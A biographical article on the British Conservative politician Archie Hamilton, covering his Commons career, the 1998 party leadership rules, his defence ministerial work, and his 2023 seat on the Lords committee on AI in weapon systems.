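# The political career of Archie Hamilton, Lord Hamilton of Epsom

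## Who is Archie Hamilton, and what did he do in the House of Commons?

Archie Hamilton, Lord Hamilton of Epsom (born 1941), is a British Conservative politician. He was MP for Epsom and Ewell, in Surrey, from 1978 to 2001, a defence minister under Margaret Thatcher and John Major, and chairman of the 1922 Committee, the organisation of Conservative backbench MPs. Since 2005 he has sat in the House of Lords as a life peer, a member who holds the seat for life and cannot pass on the title. His name comes up in discussions of military AI because in 2023 he sat on the AI in Weapon Systems Committee, a temporary Lords select committee on autonomous weapon systems. These are weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets with little or no further human action, though the UK government has declined to adopt an official definition.

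Most of Hamilton's jobs in the Commons outside the Ministry of Defence consisted mainly of telling Conservative leaders what their MPs thought and telling the MPs what their leaders wanted.

### Early career and the 1978 by-election

Hamilton served as a lieutenant in the Coldstream Guards, an infantry regiment, from 1960 to 1962. *The Hon Archie Hamilton MP*, a biographical note from his years as armed forces minister, describes this as a short service commission, so he was never a career soldier. He went into business, and UK Parliament's *Lord Hamilton of Epsom* lists him as a director of Tower Assets from 1971 to 1973 and managing director of British Quadruplex in 1974. The biographical note adds that he farmed and owned a small engineering company. From 1968 to 1971 he was a councillor in Kensington and Chelsea, where he sat on the housing and welfare committees.

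Hamilton stood for Parliament in Dagenham, in east London, in both general elections of 1974 and lost to Labour each time. In September 1977 the Conservatives in Epsom and Ewell, a much more winnable seat, adopted him as their candidate. The seat fell vacant when its MP, Sir Peter Rawlinson, went to the Lords. Hamilton won the by-election on 27 April 1978 with 28,242 votes, or 63.6 per cent, and a majority of 20,928 over Labour. The Conservative share rose by nearly ten percentage points, while the Liberal share fell by almost fourteen. The pop impresario Jonathan King, standing as a Royalist, came fourth with 2,350 votes.

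### Aide, whip and junior minister

After the Conservatives won the May 1979 general election, Hamilton became parliamentary private secretary to David Howell, first at the Department of Energy and then at Transport. A parliamentary private secretary is an MP who assists a minister, unpaid, and keeps the minister in touch with backbenchers. The holder is not a minister, though many ministers start in this role.

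In May 1982 he joined the whips, who organise a party's votes and report its members' opinions to its leaders. UK Parliament's *Parliamentary career* lists him as an assistant whip until October 1984 and then as a Lord Commissioner of the Treasury, a more senior whip's post despite its name, until September 1986.

UK departments have three ranks of minister. The lowest is parliamentary under-secretary of state, followed by minister of state and then secretary of state, who heads the department. Hamilton started at the lowest rank in September 1986, as under-secretary for defence procurement. He left nine months later, after the 1987 election, to become Thatcher's parliamentary private secretary. This was formally a demotion from minister to unpaid aide, but it gave him regular access to the prime minister.

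### Working for Thatcher, 1987–88

Ian Gow had been Thatcher's Parliamentary Private Secretary from 1979 to 1983. According to Bale (2026), in *Why a Prime Minister needs a Parliamentary Private Secretary*, those who worked for her widely thought him the best she ever had. Hamilton held the job for little more than a year, but his typed minutes to her survive and show closely what the work involved.

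Much of Hamilton's work was sitting in on meetings and tallying MPs' views. The government was about to replace local property rates with the community charge, a flat-rate tax on adults soon known as the poll tax. Hamilton's minute of October 1987 describes a session at which the environment secretary, Nicholas Ridley, listened to about 70 MPs and three peers. About 20 asked questions, and all but five of them wanted the charge brought in as soon as possible. Hamilton named objectors and gave their reasons. Philip Goodhart thought the charge an administrative nightmare, and Bill Shelton worried about Lambeth.

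In December ministers faced the same backbench committee again. Hamilton reported in a minute of 11 December 1987 that the "usual list of disillusioned" would still abstain or vote against, but that the ministers' performance had stopped support from slipping further. This was too hopeful. In April 1988 the Conservative MP Michael Mates led a serious rebellion with an amendment to band the charge, and the government had to fight to defeat it.

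Hamilton's next problem was that he had arranged drinks for 9 May between Thatcher and the MPs who specialised in defence, who included two leading rebels. Mates chaired the defence select committee, and Barney Hayhoe was a member. In his minute *Drinks for MPs* (1988), Hamilton told her this and urged her to go ahead, since the subject had nothing to do with the tax and backbenchers valued the meetings as a "channel of communication". The Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *MT's private files for 1988* reproduces her grudging one-word reply, "Just …"

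According to the Foundation's account, Hamilton, as Thatcher's parliamentary private secretary, warned her before she met the officers of the 1922 Committee on 26 January 1988 that they meant to say a large majority and a weak opposition were making the government look "dictatorial and insensitive to criticism". She took it badly. On another occasion he went to a backbench meeting to make sure that Alan Clark, a trade minister who had tried to act against the sale of Canadian seal furs, publicly dropped the plan, as agreed. Hamilton reported back that most of the MPs had left long before the end, and the Foundation detects some satisfaction in his report.

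Thatcher invited ministers and backbenchers to lunch on Mondays, and she complained that the guest lists had too many juniors. In minutes headed *Lunch for Colleagues* (1988), Hamilton offered her alternative sets of guests for two dates, with reserves in brackets. He explained that the previous lunch had seemed unbalanced because two senior colleagues were away. The files also contain draft seating plans, which she studied and sometimes changed.

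In a minute to the chief whip dated 23 June 1988, Hamilton (1988) wrote that governments had let the role of parliamentary private secretary decline over the years. He thought most of these aides did little more than attend the odd ministerial meeting, help with questions and "pair" their ministers, which means arranging for an opposition MP to miss a vote when the minister must. He proposed collecting the best practice and passing it on to all ministers. He also wanted ministers to give the aides talks on how to run a department, a job he called completely different from a backbencher's. His reasons were partly morale and partly training, since he thought closer contact with departments would make the aides better ministers later. A month later he returned to the Ministry of Defence as minister of state for the armed forces, and he stayed until May 1993.

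### A senior backbencher

He received a knighthood in 1994 and served on committees, as former ministers often do. UK Parliament lists him as a member of the select committee on Standards in Public Life from November 1994 to November 1995, and of the Committee on Standards and Privileges, which deals with complaints about MPs' conduct, from October 1996 to March 1997. According to biographies, he also served on the Intelligence and Security Committee, which oversees the intelligence agencies, from 1994 to 1997. Parliament's list omits this committee, possibly because the prime minister, not the House, appointed its members at the time.

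Hamilton's seat on the executive of the 1922 Committee was more useful for what followed. The Independent listed him among the executive's members when Sir Marcus Fox was chairman. Despite its name, the committee dates from April 1923, when MPs first elected in 1922 set it up to help one another. According to *Leadership elections*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Johnston, 2019), its chairman has access to the party leader and keeps the leadership informed of backbench opinion. The committee has also traditionally organised the ballots for a new leader.

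### The 1997 leadership contest

On 1 May 1997 the Conservatives lost office in a landslide that left them with 165 MPs, and 164 a week later, when Sir Michael Shersby, the member for Uxbridge, died. Major resigned as leader. Fox, who would have run the contest to replace him, had lost his seat, so the MPs had to choose a 1922 chairman before they could choose a leader. Five stood: Hamilton, the former cabinet minister John MacGregor, Edward Leigh, John Townend and John Butterfill. (UK Parliament dates Hamilton's chairmanship from 1 May, but the vote came later that month.)

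Hamilton narrowly beat MacGregor on a second ballot. Bevins (1997), in *Diehard right-winger wins pivotal 1922 role*, presented the result as a victory for the right and for MPs who wanted to keep the leadership vote to themselves. One MP called it "a nail in the heart of Ken Clarke's chances"; Clarke was the leading pro-European candidate. Others pointed out that both new vice-chairmen were pro-Europeans.

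The dispute over who should vote reached the 1922 Committee within days. Robin Hodgson, chairman of the National Union, the party's voluntary wing, wanted the wider party to have 20 per cent of the vote. Brian Mawhinney, the outgoing party chairman, suggested 15 per cent. Hamilton told the committee that the existing rules would stand, so only MPs would vote. Nobody asked a question, and the meeting ended after ten minutes. One leading activist had already called Hamilton a "dinosaur out of the dark ages" (Bevins, 1997, *Tory faithful denied vote on leader*). He accepted that future contests would have a "very much wider franchise", but would not go as far as one member, one vote. He planned to put options to the party conference in October and let MPs settle the package by the end of the year.

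The 1997 contest used rules dating from 1965. To win on the first ballot, a candidate needed the votes of more than half of all Conservative MPs (83) and a lead over the runner-up equal to 15 per cent of them (25). The second ballot required only the 83 votes, and if no one reached that, the top two went to a run-off. On 10 June Clarke led with 49 votes to William Hague's 41, and three other candidates shared the remaining 74. On 17 June Clarke won 64 votes, Hague 62 and John Redwood 38. Hague won the run-off two days later by 92 votes to 70. Local parties had held ballots to advise their MPs, and constituency chairmen had clearly preferred Clarke.

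### The 1998 leadership rules

Hague had promised in his campaign to give members a say. Kelly, in a 2003 chapter on the party's reorganisation, suggests that the resistance of MPs like Hamilton suited the new leader because it let him pose as the champion of the grass roots against the parliamentary establishment. The MPs first offered an electoral college, which would have split the vote between themselves and the members. Activists were openly angry at the October conference. By January 1998 the officers of the 1922 executive, chaired by Hamilton, had backed a full members' ballot, which Brown (1998), in *Tories to choose leader by one member, one vote*, called a U-turn.

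On 14 January the MPs voted by 110 to 36 to replace the annual chance to challenge a leader with a vote of no confidence. They also cast 102 votes for one member, one vote, 24 for the existing system and 23 for other options, according to Brown (1998), in *Politics*.

The party still had to decide how many MPs it should take to force a confidence vote. An early version of the rules set the figure at a quarter of the parliamentary party, or 41 MPs. A week after the vote Hague was trying to raise the existing 10 per cent to 20, and on 21 January the 1922 Committee argued about it. With 164 MPs, 10 per cent meant 17 signatures and 20 per cent meant 33. The executive went back to Hague the next day and they agreed on 15 per cent. Brown (1998), in *Tory rebels force Hague to back down on leadership rules*, quotes a former minister as saying that people "just didn't like being pushed around". Brown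 credits the bargain to the executive as a body, so it is unclear how far Hamilton himself pressed for the lower number.

He certainly had a hand in the final text. Kelly names him, with Hodgson and the new party chairman, Lord Parkinson, as the three who drew up *The Fresh Future*, the white paper of February 1998 that set out the new party constitution. Its leadership rules worked like this for a party of 164 MPs:

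1. **Letters.** At least 15 per cent of Conservative MPs write to the chairman of the 1922 Committee to ask for a confidence vote. Fifteen per cent of 164 is 24.6, so it takes 25.
2. **Confidence vote.** Conservative MPs vote for or against the leader. If all 164 take part, the leader needs 83 to survive. A leader who wins is safe from another challenge for 12 months. A leader who loses must resign and cannot stand again in the contest that follows.
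3. **MPs' ballots.** MPs vote in rounds, and the candidate in last place drops out each time, until two remain.
4. **Members' ballot.** Every party member has a postal vote between those two, and the candidate with more than half the votes becomes leader.

If a leader simply resigns, the party goes straight to the MPs' ballots.

Earlier results show how much the new rules changed. In 1990 Thatcher beat Michael Heseltine by 204 votes to 152 but faced a second ballot because her lead fell short of 15 per cent. Under the new rules, 204 votes in a confidence vote would have kept her in office and protected her for a year, though some MPs might have voted differently with no rival on the ballot. In 1997 the second-ballot figures would have eliminated Redwood and sent Clarke and Hague to a vote of the members. Macintyre (1998), in *The Tories take a few baby steps towards democracy*, thought that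 Clarke would probably have won, so the system Hague was introducing might well have denied him the leadership.

Macintyre broadly admired the reform but expected it to make leaders harder to remove. He argued that members tend to favour the incumbent and might pick the successor closest to the leader MPs had just thrown out, so the MPs with the most reason to rebel would also have the most reason to hesitate. Oborne (2001), in *Buffer Zone*, worried that the chairman could protect or undermine a leader, because only the chairman saw the letters and decided whether there were enough of them. Oborne did not accuse Hamilton of doing either, and described him as "upstanding" and "semi-articulate".

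Kelly's more fundamental objection concerns *The Fresh Future*, the document Hamilton helped to write. It also created a party board with wide powers over local associations. The voluntary party would elect only five of the board's seventeen members, and the electors would be about a thousand senior officials, not the whole membership. In Kelly's account, the MPs' concession on the leadership, weeks before members voted on the whole package, drew attention away from this. Denham, in *Choosing Party Leaders*, likewise treats the leadership vote as partly a trade for centralising reforms that members might otherwise have refused. Members approved the package in March 1998 by 110,165 votes to 4,425, but only a third of the ballot papers were returned. Strafford (2022) makes a similar complaint in *Members should lose their vote for the leader but regain control*, arguing that the 1998 constitution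 removed the checks members had once had on the party's headquarters, and would give up the leadership vote to get them back.

Hamilton never had to run a contest under the new rules. He last spoke in the Commons on 9 May 2001 and did not stand at that year's general election. Sources date the end of his time as an MP to either 14 May, when Parliament was dissolved and all MPs lost their seats, or 7 June, the day of the election. His departure slightly delayed the contest to replace Hague, who resigned on 8 June. The party could not begin it until the 1922 Committee had chosen a new chairman, Sir Michael Spicer, on 27 June.

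The first ballot then produced a tie for last place, which the rules did not explicitly cover, and all five candidates went through to the next round. A more serious weakness, which emerged later, was that the members could choose a leader whom most MPs had not supported. In the last MPs' ballot Iain Duncan Smith had 54 votes out of 166, one more than Michael Portillo and five fewer than Clarke. The members then chose him over Clarke by 155,933 to 100,864. In October 2003 Spicer received the 25 letters needed for a confidence vote, which Duncan Smith lost by 90 to 75. MPs nominated only one successor, Michael Howard, so the members did not get a vote.

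Howard tried in 2005 to return the final decision to MPs. MPs gave the change the two-thirds support it needed, but the National Convention, made up largely of constituency officers, did not. Sir Desmond Swayne, a Conservative MP who had opposed the 1998 reform, objects that a members' ballot adds weeks to a choice MPs could make in hours, but he doubts that members would willingly give up the ballot.

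## What did he do as a defence minister?

Hamilton held two posts at the Ministry of Defence, with a year as Thatcher's aide in between. According to UK Parliament, he was parliamentary under-secretary for defence procurement from 10 September 1986 to 12 June 1987 and minister of state for the armed forces from 25 July 1988 to 26 May 1993. Thatcher appointed him to both posts, though some profiles mention only John Major as his prime minister in the second. Hamilton had been armed forces minister for more than two years when Major succeeded her in November 1990.

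In both jobs he answered to the defence secretary, who took the big decisions. George Younger held that post at first, followed by Tom King from 1989 and Malcolm Rifkind from 1992. The junior ministers split the work by subject. In a debate of October 1991, recorded in Hansard (1991), the official report of Parliament, the procurement minister spoke on equipment and nuclear issues, and Hamilton on personnel. The division was similar in 1987. When a Conservative MP asked about the Tornado fighter and the RAF's air defences, Hansard (1987) records that Hamilton answered on the aircraft and his colleague John Stanley on the defences.

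### Buying equipment, 1986–87

In his procurement job, Hamilton expected the ministry to place about £9 billion of contracts in the financial year 1986–87, according to Hansard (1987). MPs repeatedly asked him about the delayed Foxhunter radar for the air defence version of the Tornado.

GEC Avionics had been developing Foxhunter since 1976 on a cost-plus contract, under which the ministry paid the company's costs plus a profit. Development should have ended by 1981. In his fullest account, in Hansard (1987), Hamilton said the company had been delivering an interim version since early 1986, against a requirement for 200 radars, and that it still fell short of what the RAF needed. He said this was because no one in Britain had developed an airborne radar of this type before. In January he had admitted to "time and cost overruns", in Hansard (1987), but gave no total cost.

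He was less forthcoming about late projects in general. On 27 January the Liberal MP Richard Wainwright asked which projects worth more than £20 million were running three months behind schedule. Hamilton replied that the terms were hard to define and the data would cost too much to collect. Sir John Farr, a Conservative, then asked whether the ministry caused delays itself by changing its specifications. Hamilton agreed that this had been a difficulty and offered fixed-price contracts as the remedy, because they would fix the specification as well as the price and delivery date (Hansard, 1987). When pressed on whether such contracts would shut out new technology, he accepted that a technical leap or a new threat could still force a change, which was quite a large exception because the ministry often bought equipment that had never been built before.

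In May 1987 Hamilton confirmed that he wanted a firm price for the remaining work on the Foxhunter radar, to replace the cost-plus arrangement (Hansard, 1987). He hoped to place the contract by the autumn, but he left the post in June. In April 1990 Alan Clark, then the procurement minister, told MPs that work was going ahead under a firm-price contract but that the Tornados were still getting interim radars (Hansard, 1990). The upgrade to the full standard would begin in 1991, ten years after development should have finished.

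### Ship defences and research spending

Hamilton also answered questions in 1987 on two subjects he raised again in the Lords in 2024, automatic ship defences and defence research.

In March 1987 an MP asked how the three services would defend themselves against aircraft at close range. For the fleet, Hamilton named Phalanx, already in service; Goalkeeper, soon to enter service; and the Seawolf missile (Hansard, 1987). Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that can find and fire at incoming missiles automatically, and Goalkeeper is a similar Dutch weapon. Hamilton chose neither gun, and the ministry had ordered six Goalkeepers by July 1984, as his predecessor John Lee told the Commons (Hansard, 1984). Hamilton's answer did not address how far the guns worked without a human operator. Phalanx was still in use when he joined the Lords committee on AI in weapons. The Royal Navy (2023) described the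 guns as automated, firing 3,000 rounds a minute, when it announced a contract worth nearly £18 million to maintain and upgrade them.

Hamilton supplied figures on defence research but no opinions. He said in Hansard's *Research and Development* that defence research and development had taken 0.6 per cent of GDP in 1985–86, and in Hansard (1987) he put planned spending for 1987–88 at £2,346 million. Most of this was development, meaning the engineering of particular weapons. His successor, Tim Sainsbury, published a breakdown in Hansard (1988) that classed only 19 per cent of the £2,186 million spent in 1986–87, or about £415 million, as research. Younger was looking for savings at the time. Dixon reported in *The Scientist* that Younger planned to look closely at projects heavy in research and development and hoped to move money into civilian science.

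### The Colin Wallace case

Hamilton held his second post for nearly five years. His own part is clearest in an episode that began on 30 January 1990, when he told the Commons that ministers had been giving it wrong information.

Colin Wallace had been an army information officer in Northern Ireland in the early 1970s. In February 1975, just after handing over the job, he delivered a restricted document to a journalist's home, and the ministry moved to dismiss him. He appealed to the Civil Service Appeal Board, which upheld the ministry's case but suggested letting him resign, and he did. Wallace later alleged that he was really forced out for refusing to take part in improper activities. He said that a project called Clockwork Orange had aimed to smear politicians, and that the authorities had covered up the abuse of boys at the Kincora home in Belfast.

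Hamilton conceded part of this in a written answer in Hansard (1990). Officials had found papers showing that secret press briefings were part of the case for creating Wallace's post. He had probably been giving such briefings already, and some may have included disinformation. Clockwork Orange had existed, at least on paper, as a plan to spread an account of the Provisional IRA, but nobody had approved it. Two junior ministers had told MPs in 1988 and 1989 that they had no evidence of any such project. Hamilton said he greatly regretted the inaccurate statements and announced that David Calcutt, a senior barrister, would examine whether the ministry had presented Wallace's case to the board fairly. He maintained that nothing in the papers supported the allegations about politicians or Kincora.

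King made a statement two days later. He said Hamilton had ordered a search of all the documents as soon as he learned of the problem (Hansard, 1990). Labour's defence spokesman, Martin O'Neill, objected that a written answer gave MPs no chance to ask questions, and the former Liberal leader Sir David Steel wanted an inquiry by senior privy councillors. King had cited an earlier inquiry into the security services by James Callaghan, then prime minister, and Merlyn Rees, who had been Northern Ireland secretary in 1975. Rees replied that the inquiry had not covered dirty tricks in Northern Ireland at all.

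Hamilton answered most of the later questions. In a late-night debate on 12 February, he told MPs that people made "massive assertions" to newspapers and then failed to bring facts to the authorities. Ken Livingstone pointed out that Sir George Terry, the chief constable who had led one of the Kincora inquiries, now thought a wider one would be wise. Hamilton replied that anyone with evidence should take it to the police (Hansard, 1990). In May he reported that an internal inquiry had explained how officials overlooked the papers, and he put its conclusions in the Commons library (Hansard, 1990).

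Calcutt reported in September and found against the ministry. Officials had spoken privately to the chairman of the appeal hearing in 1975, which "should not have happened" and had probably affected the result. They had also not made the full range of Wallace's duties clear to the board. The government accepted the findings and paid Wallace £30,000. Wallace's MP, Sir Michael Marshall, said officials had "nobbled" the chairman and asked what they had told him. Hamilton refused to say, except that it was sensitive and had nothing to do with Kincora or the smearing of politicians.

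Hamilton's remarks in the same debate, on 31 October (Hansard, 1990), raise a question about his candour in January. He said that ministers had learned of the private contact when the errors came to light, and had commissioned Calcutt for that reason. In January he had announced Calcutt's inquiry without mentioning the contact. He also said the errors had been discovered about a year before the October debate, so ministers had known about them for some months before correcting them. Wallace's own account, in Lobster's *Misleading Parliament*, is partisan but fits this timing, since it dates a letter from the defence secretary to Thatcher about the case to 25 September 1989. Hamilton said the delay was because officials needed to review the files. As the government's supporters pointed out, he volunteered the correction, although it was incomplete.

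### Women at sea

A week after the Wallace answer, on 5 February 1990, Hamilton announced that members of the Women's Royal Naval Service would serve at sea in surface ships. The Navy Board and ministers had decided this together, partly because the navy feared a shortage of sailors. Hamilton's figures in Hansard (1990) show that 278 ratings and 90 officers had volunteered by early May. The change did not cover submarines, and Hamilton said in Hansard (1991) that the obstacle was privacy in cramped boats, not principle. He added that the navy was looking at whether women could serve in submarines later.

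### Injured and dead soldiers

Hamilton's documented part in the 1991 Gulf War came after the fighting, when he had to account for British soldiers killed by friendly fire. On 26 February, two American A-10 aircraft destroyed two Warrior armoured vehicles of the Royal Regiment of Fusiliers in southern Iraq, killing nine men and injuring eleven. The ministry did not publish reports by boards of inquiry, so Hamilton set out the findings in a written answer on 24 July in Hansard (1991).

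The British air liaison officer had meant the A-10s to attack Iraqi armour more than 20 km to the east. He said he gave the pilots the grid reference, but they denied receiving it. They relied on a description from the pilot of a departing F-16 and found what they took to be about 50 Iraqi tanks and support vehicles. The lead pilot flew over at 15,000 and 8,000 feet, looked through binoculars and saw no friendly markings. Each aircraft then fired one missile.

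The board blamed neither the Fusiliers nor the liaison officer, and could not establish why the pilots had mistaken the vehicles. On a later reconnaissance flight, the Warriors' fluorescent panels were visible only from 6,000 feet, which might explain why the A-10 pilots missed them. But the type of vehicle was recognisable from 14,000 feet, which made the mistake hard to understand. The board recommended a study of better recognition systems, and a rule that every mission brief include a grid reference, which the pilots must acknowledge. Hamilton reported in November that studies were under way (Hansard, 1991).

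John Hughes, a Labour MP with a constituent among the dead, called the inquiry a charade and its report a whitewash. In a half-hour debate on 6 December, he complained that the board had not met until May, that the ministry had published the findings too late for a debate before the summer recess, and that its letter to the families gave the wrong date for the deaths. Hughes spoke for 25 minutes. Hamilton used the remaining five to offer condolences, object to the word "murdered" and go over the events again, and he was still explaining how boards of inquiry worked when the Hansard (1991) record ends. The following May, an inquest found that the nine men had been killed unlawfully. Hansard (1992) shows that Rifkind, not Hamilton, answered for the government.

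Hamilton also got into trouble over three guardsmen who had lost their legs in an explosion on a training range in Canada. He had said in a television interview that they could still do "sedentary jobs that people like me have". The programme's publicity made this sound callous, and in a debate on 1 July he read out the longer quotation. He said he had been talking about the men's efforts to come to terms with their injuries, and had known that one of them was looking for a job. MPs were more concerned about compensation, which the ministry would pay on top of pensions only if it was legally liable. This meant the men had to show negligence. David Winnick, the Labour MP for one of them, compared this with the £370,000 awarded to a Channel Tunnel worker who had lost both legs. Hamilton held to the rule, but Hansard (1991) records him telling the House that he had that day instructed officials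 to offer the men's solicitors a meeting.

### Options for Change and Bosnia

King announced Options for Change, the plan to shrink the forces after the Cold War, in July 1990. A year later he set out plans to cut the Army by more than 40,000 over four years (Hansard, 1991). Hamilton had to defend the plan and handle its effects on people. When O'Neill asked about morale, Hamilton replied only that the services understood the need for the study (Hansard, 1991).

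He made a fuller case in the July 1991 debate. The Soviet Union was withdrawing its troops from eastern Europe, and he expected the number of its divisions west of the Urals to fall from 138 in 1989 to between 70 and 75 by 1995. NATO would then have weeks of warning before a full-scale attack instead of days.

By February 1993 the argument had moved on to whether the remaining soldiers could do all that the government asked of them. The Commons Defence Committee wanted to cancel every planned merger of infantry regiments. Hamilton said that this would cost £200 million a year and that the committee had not suggested where to find the money. The Conservative MP Winston Churchill, grandson of the wartime prime minister, replied that redundancies would cost £350 million in each of the next two years. Hamilton answered that redundancy was a one-off cost, while the government would have to pay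 for the regiments indefinitely.

John Reid, for Labour, thought the government had set the size of the forces to suit the Treasury and only then looked for a strategy. He noted that between July 1990 and July 1991 the planned total had moved only from 255,000 to 246,000, despite the end of the Warsaw Pact and a war in the Gulf. Hamilton said there would be fewer tasks, because garrisons were leaving Berlin and Hong Kong and the force in Germany was falling by more than half. But he accepted that soldiers were getting too little time between tours, and would until the reorganisation finished in 1995. Rifkind had already eased the cuts three weeks earlier by adding 3,000 to the planned strength of the Army and keeping two more battalions.

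In September 1992, as Britain prepared to send another 1,800 troops to Bosnia to protect aid convoys, Hamilton appeared before the Defence Committee. According to *MPs attempt to clarify troops' role in Bosnia* (Kirby, 1992), he said the troops would escort convoys whose passage had been negotiated, could return fire if ambushed, and were not there to impose peace. Asked how long they would stay, he said he had "absolutely no idea". He later ruled out air support, saying it would probably escalate the conflict (Hansard, *Yugoslavia*), and in January 1993 he called the rules on self-defence satisfactory (Hansard, 1993).

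This was a narrow mission. Hamilton told the Commons in February that the troops had escorted 279 convoys carrying 20,000 tonnes of aid, but he acknowledged that some of the food was reaching the combatants and that the soldiers could do nothing to stop ethnic cleansing. Reid supported the limited mandate.

But Reid got the most damaging admission of the debate (Hansard, 1993). The Army was to tell 1,308 officers and 5,152 soldiers the next morning that it was making them redundant. All the soldiers had volunteered, but 628 of the officers had not. Reid asked whether officers under fire in Bosnia might be among them. Hamilton said that a small number might, as might some in Northern Ireland. He argued that exempting them would delay the news for everyone who had volunteered, and that he could not treat men differently depending on where they were risking their lives. Hamilton left the government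 three months later.

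## How did he come to sit on the Lords committee on AI in weapons?

The documents that set up the AI in Weapon Systems Committee list Hamilton as a member but give no reason for choosing him. The parties put several other former defence ministers on similar committees on the same day, which suggests that he was probably chosen for his defence background.

### Peerage and earlier committees

Hamilton was out of Parliament for four years after he left the Commons. His life peerage was announced in May 2005, and he took his seat in the Lords on 28 June.

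Much of the detailed work of the Lords happens in select committees, small groups of members who take evidence on a subject and publish reports. UK Parliament dates the first of Hamilton's to November 2006, when he joined the EU sub-committee on foreign affairs, defence and development policy. He stayed until April 2010, then moved to the economic and financial affairs sub-committee until March 2015. (Parliament lists this as two memberships, because international trade dropped out of the sub-committee's title in May 2012.)

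In December 2015 he returned to security matters when he joined the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy, which has members from both Houses. He served until April 2017 and rejoined that November. Parliament's record shows that he left on 1 July 2019, although Wikipedia implies that he is still a member. He probably left because the House of Lords' rule book, the *Companion to the Standing Orders*, requires members of most committees to step down after three successive parliamentary sessions, and he had by then sat in three.

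When the AI committee began work, Hamilton had spent more than six years on Lords committees that dealt at least partly with defence or security, but he had not sat on any select committee for three and a half years. UK Parliament also lists him as a trustee of the National Army Museum from 2012 and of the charity Supporting Wounded Veterans from 2017.

### How the Lords chose the subject

The Lords usually sets up four temporary committees a year, each to investigate one subject and then disband. Any member can propose a subject. The Liaison Committee, which shares out the money and staff for committee work, picks from the proposals and asks the House to approve its choices.

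The House of Lords Liaison Committee had 20 proposals to choose from for 2023, according to its report *New committee activity in 2023* (2022). Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat who had chaired an earlier Lords inquiry into AI, proposed the one on AI in weapons. Lord Lisvane, who went on to chair the new committee, also credited him with the idea in a debate reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2024), a website that republishes Hansard.

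Hamilton's name is not on any of the 20 proposals, so he had no formal part in getting the subject adopted. Neither did Lisvane or the former defence secretary Lord Browne, who might seem more obvious backers. Lisvane had signed a proposal on how Parliament scrutinises secondary legislation, and Browne had asked for an inquiry into food insecurity.

The Liaison Committee drew up a shortlist on 17 October 2022 and heard from the lead proposers on 28 November. Under its four published criteria, an inquiry should make the best use of members' knowledge and experience, complement the work of Commons committees, cross departmental boundaries and be able to finish within a year.

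There was a good case for an inquiry into AI in weapons. The Ministry of Defence had published an AI strategy in June 2022, with a policy statement requiring "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify and attack targets. Campaigners complained that the ministry had not explained how it would decide what was appropriate. Clement-Jones's earlier committee had recommended in 2018 that the government align its definition of autonomous weapons with other countries'. The government did not act on this at first. It later adopted NATO's definitions of "autonomous" and "automated" systems, but the ministry still had no working definition of autonomous weapons. According to UNA-UK, a charity that campaigns in support of the United Nations, Clement-Jones's committee had also said that military AI merited its own committee, and no committee in either House had yet concentrated on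 it.

The Liaison Committee suggested seven lines of inquiry, including whether the ministry's strategy and ethical safeguards were good enough, whether existing international humanitarian law could regulate these weapons, and what was holding up an international agreement. The House approved the four new inquiries on 15 December. In the short exchange recorded by Parallel Parliament (2022), several peers regretted that none of the four would review how an existing Act was working, but nobody objected to the one on weapons.

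Party managers have some influence at this stage. In 2019 the Labour peer Lord Campbell-Savours complained that "Whips work the committee" and wanted them off it, according to Parallel Parliament's *Review of Investigative and Scrutiny Committees (Liaison Committee Report) Debate* (2019). When the Liaison Committee made its final choice for 2023, two whips, the Earl of Courtown for the Conservatives and Lord Kennedy of Southwark for Labour, were standing in for absent colleagues. But this decision covered only the subjects of the new committees, and their members were chosen later.

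### How the committee got its members

The Committee of Selection proposes the members of a new committee to the House. In practice, the names come through the party whips' offices, known as the "usual channels", and the House normally accepts them without a vote, according to *Select Committees in the House of Lords*, a general guide. The *Companion* sets no formal rule for the balance between parties, but the guide says a committee's party balance reflects that of the whole House.

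The Liberal Democrats' leader in the Lords, Jim Wallace, and their chief whip, Dick Newby, made the party's choices in an earlier round of appointments, according to Liberal Democrat Voice, a website for party members. If the Conservatives worked similarly in 2023, their whips would have put Hamilton's name forward. He may have asked for the place, or they may have approached him.

On 31 January 2023 Lord Gardiner of Kimble, the Senior Deputy Speaker, moved the motion that created the committee. The committee was to consider "the use of artificial intelligence in weapon systems" and make recommendations by 30 November. It could send for people and papers, appoint specialist advisers and meet outside Westminster. The motion named 13 members "as proposed by the Committee of Selection" and gave no details of their careers.

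Gardiner moved the motion together with 25 others on committees. In a speech of a few lines (Parallel Parliament, 2023), he explained that the motions would rotate the membership of existing committees and set up the year's special inquiries, and he thanked the members who were leaving. The House agreed without debate.

| Original member | Party or group | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Lord Lisvane (chair) | Crossbench | Former Clerk of the House of Commons, its most senior official |
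| Lord Browne of Ladyton | Labour | Defence secretary, 2006–08 |
| Baroness Symons of Vernham Dean | Labour | Defence procurement minister, 1999–2001 |
| Lord Houghton of Richmond | Crossbench | Chief of the defence staff, 2013–16 |
| Lord Hamilton of Epsom | Conservative | Defence minister, 1986–87 and 1988–93 |
| Baroness Anderson of Stoke-on-Trent | Labour | Former MP with links to the Royal Navy |
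| Baroness Hodgson of Abinger | Conservative | Member of the National Security Strategy committee until that day |
| Lord Clement-Jones | Liberal Democrat | Proposed the inquiry; chaired the earlier one on AI |
| Lord Grocott | Labour | Former aide to Tony Blair and Lords chief whip |
| Baroness Doocey | Liberal Democrat | Former London Assembly member |
| Bishop of Coventry | Bishop | Church of England bishop |
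| Viscount Camrose | Conservative | Hereditary peer |
| Lord Fairfax of Cameron | Conservative | Hereditary peer |

Crossbenchers are peers who belong to no party group.

In March, during the inquiry, Camrose became the government's minister for AI, and on 27 March the House replaced him on the committee with another Conservative, Lord Sarfraz. The motion, in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Debate* (2023), did not mention the Committee of Selection. The rules allowed this because the Senior Deputy Speaker can fill a casual vacancy without consulting that committee.

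Anderson attended on 20 April, according to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), but later left because of her work on Labour's front bench. By 7 September neither she nor Symons was on the committee, which listed Lord Mitchell and Lord Triesman among the 13 members present. Hamilton attended both sessions and served for the whole inquiry. His membership ended on 23 November, about a week before the committee published its report, which Computer Weekly's *Lords committee urges caution on UK use of autonomous weapons* dates to 1 December.

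### Did his defence background get him the seat?

Four of the 13 original members had been defence ministers or had led the armed forces: Hamilton, Browne, Symons and Houghton. Very few of the nearly 800 members of the Lords at the time had held such posts, so whoever drew up the list was almost certainly looking for defence experience. Hamilton was the only former defence minister among the four original Conservatives.

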